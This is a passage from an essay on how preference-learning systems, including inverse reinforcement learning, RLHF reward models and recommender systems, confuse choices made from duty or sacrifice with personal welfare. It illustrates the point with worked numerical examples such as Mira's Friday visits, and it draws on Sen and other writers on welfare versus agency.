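Each of them visits nine times in ten, so a learner has to see them in other circumstances to distinguish them. Suppose Mira's cousin sits with the aunt on some Fridays, which removes all of Mira's duty. Only the −5 remains, and the formula puts her probability of choosing the concert at 1 ÷ (1 + e^−5), or 99 percent. A learner with records of both kinds of Friday can work out that w = −5 and therefore d = 7.2. The estimate of w will be rough, because there is about an even chance that Mira never visits in 100 Fridays with the cousin. In that case the learner could conclude only that the concert is much better for her.

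The calculation also goes wrong if Mira still feels some duty when the cousin is there. Suppose he is careless and she still feels 2 units. She then chooses the concert 95 percent of the time, and the learner estimates w at −3. If she still feels 6 units, she visits 73 percent of the time, and the learner again infers that visiting is better for her.

A learner who sees what Mira chooses when her duty lapses completely still can't tell whether she otherwise visits from duty or from worry. Tara, another niece, has no sense of duty but worries when her aunt is alone. She gets 3 units of welfare from a visit and 8 from a concert, but worry reduces the 8 to 0.8 if her aunt is alone. The visit is therefore better for her by 2.2 on ordinary Fridays and worse by 5 when her cousin is there, so her choices match Mira's in both cases. In Sen's terms, Tara acts from sympathy and Mira from commitment.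 By comparing Fridays with and without the cousin, a learner can infer how much it matters to each woman that her aunt is alone, but not whether the concern affects her own welfare. To find that out, someone would have to ask each of them how the concert was, as with Norma, whose guilt didn't show in how she divided money.

### Rewards, planners and Occam's razor

So far we have assumed that the learner starts with a correct model of how Mira's ranking produces her choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer has to infer both from the person's behaviour.

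"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. For the proof, it is enough to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the person for longer can't solve this, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

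One might expect Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to rule out such a strange planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For Mira, these would include the following:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner makes her visit anyway.
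- In each situation, she wants only to do the very thing she does.
- In each situation, she wants anything except what she does, and her planner always picks what she wants least.

They also argue that every sensible explanation has an opposite of about the same length. In the exponential formula, multiplying both β and all the utilities by −1 changes none of the probabilities. With β = −1, the visit is worse for Mira by 2.2, and she goes because she tends to choose the worse option. This happens to give the right sign for an ordinary Friday, but it also implies that she dislikes the concerts she attends when her cousin is with her aunt.

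Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument about simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only by already knowing which explanation is sensible. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and that it cannot deduce these from observation alone. Without these assumptions, whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some possible reward function.

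Mira's case requires a further assumption, because irrationality isn't the problem. A learner with an exact model of her planner would recover her total of 2.2 but could not determine how much of it was welfare.

### How much a learner can identify

Results that take the planner as given are more encouraging. Kang describes one that the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 and machine-learning researchers restated in their own terms in 2021. If a person follows the exponential formula and takes account of the future, her behaviour determines her reward function up to a particular kind of adjustment that moves reward between the present and the future.

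Suppose a visit leaves Mira's aunt cheerful the next week, a concert leaves her lonely, and Mira gives next week 0.9 times the weight of this week. Mira's choices stay the same if we add 10 to her reward for anything she does in a week when her aunt is cheerful and subtract 9 from her reward for any action that makes the next week cheerful. The visit loses 9 relative to the concert, but the cheerful week that follows is worth 10 more, which is 9 after discounting. She likes visiting under one reward function, but under the other she may dislike it and go for the sake of the following week. The difference would matter if a nurse began to keep the aunt cheerful whatever Mira did.

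Econometricians often remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation. A well-known model of bus maintenance uses engine replacement as the anchor and takes the cost of a new engine as given. An analyst could similarly anchor the concert at its true welfare value of 8. In the simple case with no effects on later weeks, he would then calculate the visit's value as 8 + 2.2 = 10.2, although its welfare value to Mira is only 3. The anchor fixes the level of the reward function but doesn't remove the influence of her duty from it.

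A good fit also doesn't show that the learner has found the person's own reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any pattern of behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen has a reward function that can explain it. If the person doesn't choose as the model assumes, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be hers.

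*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards researchers already know and using it to learn how behaviour relates to reward, without assuming a particular planner. Suitable tasks are hard to find for Mira. Duty never comes up in games with small prizes, so a learner trained on them will interpret her Fridays as though they were games. Researchers could use real evenings instead, but they would need an independent measure of how good each evening was for her, such as her own reports.

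A more cautious learner could report a range instead of a single answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies this approach to the actions an AI agent might take under any model compatible with its past behaviour. A learner that had seen Mira only on ordinary Fridays would have to report that she might visit almost always or almost never when her cousin is there. That is a weak prediction, but it would show a designer that the record doesn't settle what she would do.

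### Learning a rule separately from a reward

A designer can have the learner treat duty as a rule that limits what a person will do, rather than as part of the reward function. The learner usually starts with a reward function and searches for options that score well but that the person avoids. If the reward function gives the visit a value of 3 for Mira and the concert a value of 8, the learner predicts that she will choose the concert 99 percent of the time. She goes only 10 percent of the time, so the learner infers a rule against leaving her aunt alone.

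This method gets the sign of her welfare right only because someone supplied that sign. Sen's as-if result applies to a learner that must infer both the reward function and the rule, since it can always explain a rule by placing the forbidden options at the bottom of her ranking.

The designer must also decide whether rules have exceptions. If the rule is absolute, the probability of a concert is zero, and Mira's ten concerts refute it. Suppose instead that the rule binds her on about 90 percent of Fridays, and that she otherwise chooses by her own welfare. This explains her record as well as a duty with a weight of 7.2 does, but the two models give different predictions for a better concert. If her favourite singer's last performance would give her 11 units instead of 8, the total for visiting under a weighed duty is −8 + 7.2 = −0.8, and she visits only 31 percent of the time. Under the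 rule, she still visits about 90 percent of the time. Varying the stakes can therefore show whether a duty outweighs other considerations or excludes them, provided the learner already knows how much she would enjoy each concert.

A learner could also compare many people, assuming that they share norms but differ in their tastes. If football fans, opera lovers and gardeners all stay home when a relative is ill, a shared rule explains this better than a shared taste. But people also have many tastes in common, so the learner might classify avoiding stale bread as a moral norm. It could also miss a private commitment. If nobody else in Mira's town thinks that nieces owe their aunts an evening a week, her visits would look like an unusual taste.

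A designer can ask people about rules directly instead of inferring the rules from behaviour. This works if people answer the question the designer meant to ask.

### What raters' judgments record

Companies that train chatbots collect human judgments on a large scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers to the same request, and a learner fits a *reward model* that predicts their comparisons. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models commonly use the exponential formula, so if 90 percent of raters prefer one answer to another, its score should be about 2.2 higher.

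Mira at least had to live with her choice. A rater usually judges an answer to someone else's request and moves on to the next. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three things that a rater's judgment might be:

- *An extension of the designers' judgment.* OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their InstructGPT model to their own preferences. When choosing raters, they used 75 percent agreement with their own labels of sensitive speech as a soft cutoff.
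- *Evidence about some fact or about a community's views.* Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. DeepMind asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice.
- *An exercise of authority.* Raters who represent the public might have some right to decide how a system behaves, much as a jury does.

A rater can make a sound judgment of any of these kinds without gaining anything. Someone who reports that an answer offers financial advice is no better off when the chatbot stops offering such advice. Treating raters' scores as gains in their own welfare and adding them up would repeat the mistake of counting every vote for the Exxon Valdez escort ships as a personal benefit to the voter.

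Coyne complains that instructions rarely tell raters which role they have. OpenAI asked them to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves a rater to guess whether to apply company policy, her own standards or those of her community. He recommends separating these questions and collecting judgments on each with a suitable method. Tan and colleagues similarly criticize developers for confusing judgments about a particular norm with preferences that take everything into account. A rater who finds an answer rude might still think it the best one available, and a single ranking doesn't record both opinions.

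In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to find the reasons for such rankings. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four chatbot answers to each of a series of requests, then scored criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how he can avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants, who were judging how the chatbot should treat somebody else, wanted it to warn him about the law. They favoured a clear moral objection, but also a neutral tone that didn't scold him.

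Participants ranked each set of answers twice, once by their own values and preferences and once by what would be best for the world. Separating the two rankings is an improvement, but a person's own values include her principles, so even her personal ranking isn't a report of what benefits her. OpenAI used the rankings and participants' reasons for them to propose changes to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. That is a reasonable use of people's views about what is right, and it requires no assumption about their welfare.

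In tests on new answers, the criteria in *CoVal* correctly identified a participant's preferred answer only a little over 60 percent of the time. Something besides the stated criteria evidently affects people's rankings, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) offers evidence of what it might be. The study analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people who had first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. These raters wrote their own requests, so some probably favoured answers that were useful to them. But length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as automated measures of the seven qualities in the text. People who said they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight, so a specific request was more informative about length than their general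 priorities were.

Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. They also note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They recommend checking whether a person answers equivalent questions consistently before treating her answers as preferences. This check is sensible, but a principled person may also answer very consistently, so it can't distinguish what she wants for herself from what she thinks is right.

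### How a learner could act on the wrong number

Three errors follow from the arithmetic of Mira's Fridays, though none of these studies of ratings tested for them in a working system.

A preference learner can impose more sacrifice on Mira than she chose. Suppose an assistant plans her Fridays by maximizing the reward function it has learned. Because the learned reward is 2.2 higher for a visit than for a concert, it books a visit every week, although she would have gone to a concert one week in ten. Over 100 Fridays, she loses ten concerts and 10 × 5 = 50 units of welfare. If the assistant's record contains no Fridays when the cousin was with her aunt, it will book visits on those evenings too, even though her aunt already has company and Mira would almost certainly have chosen the concert.

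A preference learner can also extend Mira's sacrifice to other people. Suppose half the people in a record are like Mira and visit nine times in ten, while the rest have no such duty and visit twice in ten. Together they visit 55 percent of the time, so a single reward function for everyone gives visiting a reward that is higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.2. The assistant then books visits for all of them. Similarly, a learner trained on meals in Sunita's village could plan small portions for her daughters.

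Learning a separate reward function for each person would avoid this, but it takes a lot of data. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between raters, especially in how they responded to length, but could estimate them only poorly from a median of six conversations per rater. Information about the individual improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved them by 1.11 points. These figures concern chatbot answers, not duties, but they show why a designer might settle for a single model for everyone.

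The third error is to treat the duty as noise. Suppose a designer assumes that people try to maximize their own enjoyment, fixes the utilities at 3 and 8, and has the learner estimate only β. For any positive β, the formula gives Mira less than an even chance of visiting, so the β that best fits her nine visits in ten is zero. In the model, a β of zero means that she chooses at random, so the designer may discard her record as useless. An assistant that then booked the concert every Friday would pick the evening she enjoys more, but it would leave her aunt alone and override a decision Mira made for good reasons.

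Ghafouri and colleagues report that developers often treat disagreement among raters as noise, filtering out the disputed items or giving them less weight. In their analysis, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts, and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of whom to exclude therefore has a large effect on what a system learns. But the result doesn't show that the excluded raters were acting on principle, and many may have been careless.

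Mira would probably pass this kind of filter if her cousin never came. If he came every other week, she would alternate between visiting her aunt and going to concerts, and her choices would look inconsistent if the learner's data left out the cousin. Adding a column for whether her aunt had company would make her choices almost perfectly predictable.

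## What recommender systems learn from dutiful behavior

A recommender system is software that selects which posts, videos or products a person sees next. It may make hundreds of these decisions in an hour, while an assistant that plans Mira's Fridays makes one a week. The system learns from Mira's responses, some of which come from a sense of duty, and it records those in the same way as the rest.

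### How a click becomes a score

Large platforms usually choose what to show in three steps (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents …*). A quick search picks out some candidates, a slower model scores each one, and a final pass adjusts the order, for example to vary what appears on the screen. The score is typically a weighted sum that combines predictions of what the user will do with estimates of quality from surveys and checks against the platform's rules. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, including whether a user would reply to a post or stay on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

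Suppose Hana reads about a distant war every evening. The reports distress her, but she thinks citizens should know what their government is supporting. A much simplified system gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a two-minute stay 8, and predicts her responses to two posts:

| Post | Like | Reply | Two-minute stay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War report | 5% | 2% | 60% | 0.05 + 0.2 + 4.8 = 5.05 |
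| Comedy clip | 30% | 1% | 10% | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

The system puts the war report first. Its predictions may be perfectly accurate without implying that the report is good for Hana. The company adds that claim when it treats a high score as a sign that she is getting what she wants, and treats getting what she wants as a benefit. It may do this when it sets the weights, or later, when it compares two versions of the system and keeps the one that holds people's attention longer.

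### Buying and giving for someone else

With purchases, the claim can be part of the formula. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, propose a shopping recommender that estimates the most a customer would pay for each item. They assume that she buys whichever item she knows about has the largest gap between that amount and its price, or buys nothing if no gap is positive. They count the gap as her welfare and the price as the seller's, so that

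*total welfare from a sale = (most she would pay − price) + price = most she would pay.*

Ruth looks after her father, and everything she has bought this year was for him. She would pay up to £60 for a cushion that prevents pressure sores, and it costs £35. The formula subtracts the price from what she would pay, which gives Ruth a benefit of £25. But the cushion relieves her father's pain, and her £60 measures how strongly she feels that he should have it. Recommending the cushion is still helpful, because she was going to look for one anyway. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the shop is serving Ruth well, because it has never suggested anything for her.

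The shop could also exploit her without changing the formula's result. If it learns that she would pay £60 and raises the price to £55, she still buys the cushion and total welfare is still £60. Heymann and colleagues, who tested their method only on simulated shoppers, mention setting prices as a possible use. A customer who buys out of duty is a good target for higher prices because she does not feel free to go without.

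The model also implies that an extra recommendation can never hurt a customer, since she can ignore it and buying nothing is always worth zero. But an extra recommendation can hurt Ruth. Once she has seen a £900 mattress that would let her father sleep through the night, not buying it means deciding that he will do without it.

The same problem is worse for Owen, who gives £5 to three in ten of the charity appeals he sees because he thinks he should. A system that learns from his gifts may show him 40 appeals a month instead of 10. If he keeps responding at the same rate, his monthly giving rises from £15 to £60 and the number of appeals he turns down rises from 7 to 28. The system has correctly predicted that he will give when asked, but his gifts are not evidence that he likes being asked. Many people will pay to avoid a request that they would feel bound to accept.

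### Sessions that last too long

Research on how engagement can diverge from benefit has paid close attention to impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it, even though they may be hoping he will take it away. Their mathematical model describes a similar platform, which sincerely tries to make its users happy but measures only how long they stay.

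Each user in the model has an impulsive side that reaches for the next item and a reflective side that decides whether to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective side, and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item there is a chance q that the reflective side still wants more, and a chance p that impulse carries the user on regardless. On average,

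*benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)*

*items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p).*

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the part when she would rather have left. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, stronger impulses have the following effect:

| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
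| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

If p rises any further, the reflective side expects a loss and the user quits, so a platform that adjusts p to maximize session length will stop at the point where she gains nothing. The platform cannot detect this problem from session length. A user who views 14 items with no impulse, because her interest lasts longer, gets a benefit of 14 × 0.5 = 7 instead of 1.

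The model contains no data about real users, but it shows why a well-meaning platform can fail. Suppose Hana reads 14 war reports in an evening, all by deliberate choice. The model gives her a benefit of 7, because her reflective side values each report at 1.5. But if 1.2 of that is duty and only 0.3 is benefit to her, her welfare from the session is 14 × (0.3 − 1) = −9.8, and she would have been much better off doing something else. A correction for impulse would miss this loss, because she read none of the reports on impulse.

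Milli and colleagues describe work in which Arpit Agarwal and colleagues look for signs of reflective approval in the timing of users' return visits, since someone who regrets a session may be slower to come back. This might distinguish Hana from someone who can't stop scrolling, but not from someone who loves military history, because Hana and the history lover both return every evening.

Lazar and colleagues similarly want recommenders to serve "considered preferences", meaning what people would choose with enough information, better options and sufficient self-control. This correction works for potato chips because the guest would eat fewer if she thought about it. But Hana reads the war reports because she has thought about it, so a system that relied more on her reflective judgment would show her at least as many.

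A recommender system that corrects for impulse might even leave a user worse off. Suppose she drifts into half an hour of comedy clips after reading the news and later thinks she should have kept reading. The system would remove the clips, which may have been the only part of the evening that did her any good.

### Asking people what they want to see

Milli and colleagues tested how well Twitter's recommender matched what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

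The algorithm's choices were rated very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). Among political tweets, its choices were rated 0.18 standard deviations lower. They were also angrier and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

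Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new top ten contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because tweets from the reader's opponents had dropped out. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Twenty tweets per person were too few to show whether people would have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents.

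These results are good evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what people say they want, but they don't show that what people say they want is good for them. On a survey, Hana would sincerely say that she wants more war reports. Someone who thinks he ought to hear the other side might also ask for posts he dislikes reading.

The study did record feelings and wishes separately, so a researcher could look for tweets that people wanted to see even though the tweets made them sadder. Some of those would be cases like Hana's. People would want to see others out of curiosity, or because they find that bad news helps them make sense of their own lives, so the researcher would still have to ask why people wanted them.

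### Paying to keep an app, and paying to be rid of it

Social pressure can also make use a misleading sign of benefit. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Real money was at stake, because some students might later receive an offer based on their answers. Among people who used the apps, the average answers were:

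| Who would give up the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, after other participants at the university had been offered money to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| The student and all other participants at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to stop using the platform. The $55 in the first row is what using TikTok is worth to the average user compared with being left out while everyone else uses it, so it doesn't show that TikTok makes users better off. Compared with a world without TikTok, using it is worth −$24 to the average user and being left out is worth −24 − 55 = −$79, so students use it to avoid the larger loss.

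The exact amounts may not apply to other people, because all the participants were students and only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Still, most users of map apps, which create much less pressure to join in, did not want to be rid of them. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for using a platform they wished would go away.

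A student who joins TikTok to avoid being left out is looking after herself, so her fear of missing out is not commitment. But part of Bursztyn and colleagues' analysis applies directly to Ruth and Owen. They show that economists' usual assumption that not using a product is worth zero can be badly misleading. They add that companies have an incentive to make life worse for people who don't use their products. A platform that earns a fee on donations similarly has a reason to make it harder for Owen to refuse, perhaps by telling him which of his friends have given.

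Asking people about a world without the product still does not separate duty from benefit. Suppose Ruth belongs to an online group for carers and answers strangers' questions late at night because they depend on her. She might be better off if the group closed, but she would pay to keep it open for their sake, so her answer would overstate how much the group benefits her. Someone else might pay to close TikTok because he thinks it harms children, even though he enjoys it. The comparison with map apps helps to rule out a general dislike of technology companies, but not a moral objection to TikTok in particular.

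### Better questions and better controls

A survey can distinguish duty from benefit only if it has separate questions about them. Hana would probably say that a war report was worth her time, because she thinks reading it was the right thing to do. The platform would learn more about her own welfare by asking how the report made her feel, or whether she would miss such reports if the war ended. Neither question is perfect, since a sad film can be well worth seeing and people are often wrong about what they would miss. Platforms still rely mainly on engagement because, as Milli and colleagues note, they rarely observe what individual users say they want.

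Controls let people correct the system. Ruth could mark purchases as being for her father, and the shop could stop treating them as evidence of her own tastes. The label would show who uses the cushion, but not whether Ruth buys it gladly or from obligation. The shop may not need that information to recommend things to her.

Owen could limit the appeals he sees, but he may feel that muting a charity is no better than refusing it. If so, the fact that he doesn't use the control would be poor evidence that he likes the appeals. Few people use such controls anyway, according to Lazar and colleagues. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) also cites evidence that controls with no effect can make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice when a real control changes a great deal. So a platform can't take users' reports that they feel in control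 as proof that it has solved the problem.

Lazar and colleagues propose replacing today's recommenders with language models that people could instruct in ordinary sentences. Users could read and correct the system's description of what they want. Hana could write that she wants to follow the war but needs to stop by nine, and Ruth could explain which purchases are for whom. These descriptions could record people's reasons, which clicks cannot. But the system would present whatever matched a user's considered goals, so it could distinguish what Hana thinks she should read from what does her good only if it asked her about both.

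### Recommending only what leaves people better off

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, build the question of benefit into the recommender. They consider leisure trips, such as dinner across town, and define the value of a trip as the enjoyment it brings minus the time and money spent on travel. Their system applies one of two rules before it suggests anything:

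- *Positive utility.* It suggests a trip only if the probability that the trip is worth taking is high enough, for example 60 percent.
- *Limited regret.* It suggests a trip only if it expects the best alternative to be no more than a set amount better.

If no trip passes, the system makes no suggestion. Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers in an imaginary city. An ordinary recommender left 39.7 percent of them worse off than if they had chosen for themselves, and either rule reduced this to between 31 and 32 percent. Even a recommender that knew everyone's true preferences left 27.8 percent worse off, partly because it did not allow for traffic. Average benefit per trip rose from 0.09 to 0.24 under the better version of the regret rule, compared with 0.38 for the recommender that knew true preferences.

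These rules address the right question, but their results depend on what the system learns from. The simulated travellers go out only to enjoy themselves, so when they report being satisfied, they mean they had a good time. If Mira were one of them, she might report being satisfied with an evening at her aunt's because she had done what she should. The system would then record the visit as a pleasure.

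The system could also undervalue her time. When a traveller is satisfied with a long trip, it lowers by 3 percent its estimate of what an hour of her time is worth. Suppose Ruth drives across the city to her father every week and always says she is satisfied. If a system of this kind learned from those drives and applied each reduction in full, 20 of them would cut its estimate from $20 an hour to about $11. It would then start suggesting restaurants an hour away, as if she didn't mind driving.

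If Mira instead reported only how much she enjoyed each evening, the system could learn that a concert gives her 8 units and a visit to her aunt gives her 3. It would expect a regret of 5 from the visit, so if the limit on regret were below 5, it would never suggest one. The system would be right about her welfare, but of little use when she wanted to know the time of the next bus to her aunt's.

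## Respecting a sacrifice without counting it as a benefit

When Mira asks when the next bus to her aunt's leaves, an assistant should tell her, even if it has correctly estimated that the concert would be better for her. How she spends her Friday is her decision. A friend who thought she was missing too many concerts might offer to sit with her aunt, but he wouldn't refuse to tell her the bus times.

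### Welfare and agency

In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1985 as *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen distinguishes a person's welfare from her agency, meaning her success in pursuing whatever she has reason to value. She may value things that do her no good. He argues that we need both perspectives because neither can subsume the other.

He also distinguishes what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes how the two distinctions combine into a grid. For Mira's Friday, it might look like this:

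| | What she achieves | What she is free to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | An evening she enjoys less than the concert | An evening at the concert |
| Agency | Her aunt has company | Making sure that her aunt has company |

Welfare and agency can change in opposite directions. A ban on visitors, for example, would raise Mira's welfare but prevent her from helping her aunt. The two also overlap, since Mira would be glad to see her aunt feeling better.

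Mira's welfare gives other people a reason to make her life better, for example by taking her to another concert. Her agency gives them a reason to let her visit, and perhaps to give her a lift. These reasons can differ in strength. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1975 that a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god has a weaker claim to help with the monument than to help getting food. A government might owe him meals but not stone, and still have no right to stop him building. Looking after a relative is different because someone else needs the help. A council that pays for a hoist so that a woman can lift her father is meeting his claim as well as hers.

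### Wanting something for a person's own sake

Stephen Darwall, who devised the example of Sheila and the cheap medicine, defines a person's welfare in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) as what anyone who cares about her should want for her own sake. A brother who cares about Sheila should want her to take the medicine and keep her memory, so the medicine is good for her. Sheila would rather spend the money on rebuilding the city, but that doesn't show that her brother is wrong about her welfare, and she may well agree with him.

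Darwall contrasts care with respect. The brother has reason to want Sheila to keep her memory because he cares about her, but he also has reason to accept that the money is hers to spend because he respects her. If he secretly used her money to buy the medicine, he would be acting out of care but failing to respect her.

One could object that the definition is circular, since caring about someone seems to mean wanting her life to go well. Darwall replies that sympathetic concern is a familiar state of mind, which we can recognize without first defining welfare.

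It is harder to explain why only some of a caring person's wishes count. A friend of Overvold's father might want the sons to go to college for the father's sake, because the father cared about nothing more. If caring friends should want this, the definition implies that the father benefited from it, and his death may no longer be a sacrifice. Darwall can say that the wish expresses respect for the father's aims instead of care for him. But then we need to tell the two kinds of wish apart, and the natural way is to ask which of them concerns the father's own good, which makes the definition circular again.

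### Valuing opportunity instead of welfare

Robert Sugden, one of the economists who doubted that people have coherent preferences beneath their mistakes, wants economists to stop measuring welfare. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes that they value opportunity. A person's opportunities are the options she could choose. If O is her old set of options and O\* her new one, she has more opportunity when

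*O\* contains everything in O and at least one thing more.*

Sugden counts this as an improvement for her whatever she goes on to choose, even if her choices are inconsistent.

The criterion works well when Mira's cousin offers to sit with Mira's aunt. Mira can still visit, but she can now also go to the concert without leaving her aunt alone. An economist can call the offer an improvement without knowing how much Mira likes music or how strong her sense of duty is. If Mira visits anyway, the economist doesn't have to claim that the visit was good for Mira.

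But many policies add some options and remove others. Suppose a council can give carers either £90 a week or a free day of respite care, in which a paid worker takes over. If a day of respite costs £70 privately, the money is better by Sugden's criterion, because a carer can buy the day and have £20 left. If it costs £120, a carer with the money would have to add £30 to get the day, while a carer with the free day could not exchange it for £90. Neither set of options contains the other, so the criterion doesn't rank them.

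An extra option can also make someone worse off. Norma would rather not have the chance to share, and Ruth can't forget the £900 mattress once she has seen it. Sugden thinks people rarely want fewer options. That is plausible for cakes and toasters, but less so for requests from people in need.

The criterion also doesn't measure how much a choice harms the person who makes it. Two carers may have the same options while one sleeps well and the other is close to collapse. An economist who looked only at opportunity would see no difference between them until the second collapsed and lost some options. A government that followed Sugden's proposal would respect people's sacrifices but have no way to tell how large they are.

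### Does separating choice from welfare invite paternalism?

Still, ignoring welfare has a political attraction. As long as economists assume that people choose what is best for them, an official who cares about people's welfare has a reason to leave them alone. Once economists accept that Mira's visits make her worse off, the official might try to stop her visiting for her own good. A machine that estimates people's welfare well could do the same to millions.

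The official needs another premise, however, to conclude that he may prevent the visit. Even an accurate estimate that the visit is worse for Mira doesn't give him that authority. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do something, though he knew that people often choose badly.

Equating choice with welfare is a weak protection against paternalism, because it works only until someone finds a mistake in the choice. The man who lives two hours from his office to be near his ill father may have misjudged the commute. Under this view, an analyst who concludes that he did no longer has a reason to respect where he lives. If we instead respect his choice because it is his to make, he doesn't have to prove that it makes him happy.

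Freedom can matter even when interference leaves the outcome unchanged. Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* gives the example of Natasha, who would choose to go out for the evening. Authorities would violate her freedom by forcing her to stay in, but also by ordering her to go out, even though she would have gone anyway. An assistant that booked Mira's visits without asking would also take a decision away from her, even if it predicted her choices perfectly, though the interference would be milder because she could cancel.

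One weakness of this answer to the paternalism objection is that most people accept some interference for a person's own good, such as seat-belt laws. Anyone who accepts those laws is weighing welfare against agency, and a larger loss of welfare then makes a stronger case for interfering. Sen's distinction shows that both matter, but not how much welfare should outweigh a given loss of agency.

An official could also deny that a choice is the person's own, for example by saying that a carer is too tired to think clearly or that deprivation has shaped what she wants. Sometimes he will be right, but he needs evidence beyond the fact that the choice is bad for her, such as evidence that she has misunderstood her options or that somebody is threatening her. Otherwise, he is using his estimate of her welfare to dismiss the decision he was supposed to respect.

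A suggestion can influence people without forcing them. An assistant that plans someone's week has to suggest something for Friday evening, and some people will accept the suggestion simply because it is there, just as employees accept a default pension rate. Telling the designers not to interfere doesn't help, because they still have to decide what the assistant suggests first.

Finally, a person can harm herself so badly that she can no longer pursue what she values. A carer who collapses from exhaustion can't look after anyone, so people who respect her agency also have a reason to worry about her welfare.

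### Planning Ruth's week

Suppose Ruth's father has just come home from hospital. She has spent every evening with him for a month, going to bed at midnight and getting up at 5:30, and she has cancelled two dental appointments. She asks an AI assistant to plan a week in which she spends every evening with her father and also sees the dentist. Her brother has offered to take over on Tuesday and Thursday, and she could go to bed at ten on any evening she spent at home. The assistant might follow one of three policies:

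| Policy | Evenings with her father | Dentist | Sleep over the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what her past choices imply | 7 | Left out | 38.5 hours |
| Maximize her estimated welfare | 0 | Included | 52.5 hours |
| Serve her plan and keep its cost visible | 7, or 5 if she accepts her brother's offer | Included | 38.5 hours, or 42.5 with the offer |

An assistant that acts on what Ruth's choices imply will conclude from her two cancelled dentist appointments that she doesn't want to go. It will then treat a sacrifice she made under pressure as a standing instruction. It may also keep booking every evening even after her father has recovered.

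An assistant that maximizes Ruth's estimated welfare makes the opposite mistake. If an evening with her father gives her 2 units of welfare and an evening at home gives her 6, staying at home all week gives her 42 units instead of 14. The estimate may be correct, but the plan leaves her father alone and is no use to her. The designers could add his welfare to the total, but the assistant would then decide how much Ruth owes him.

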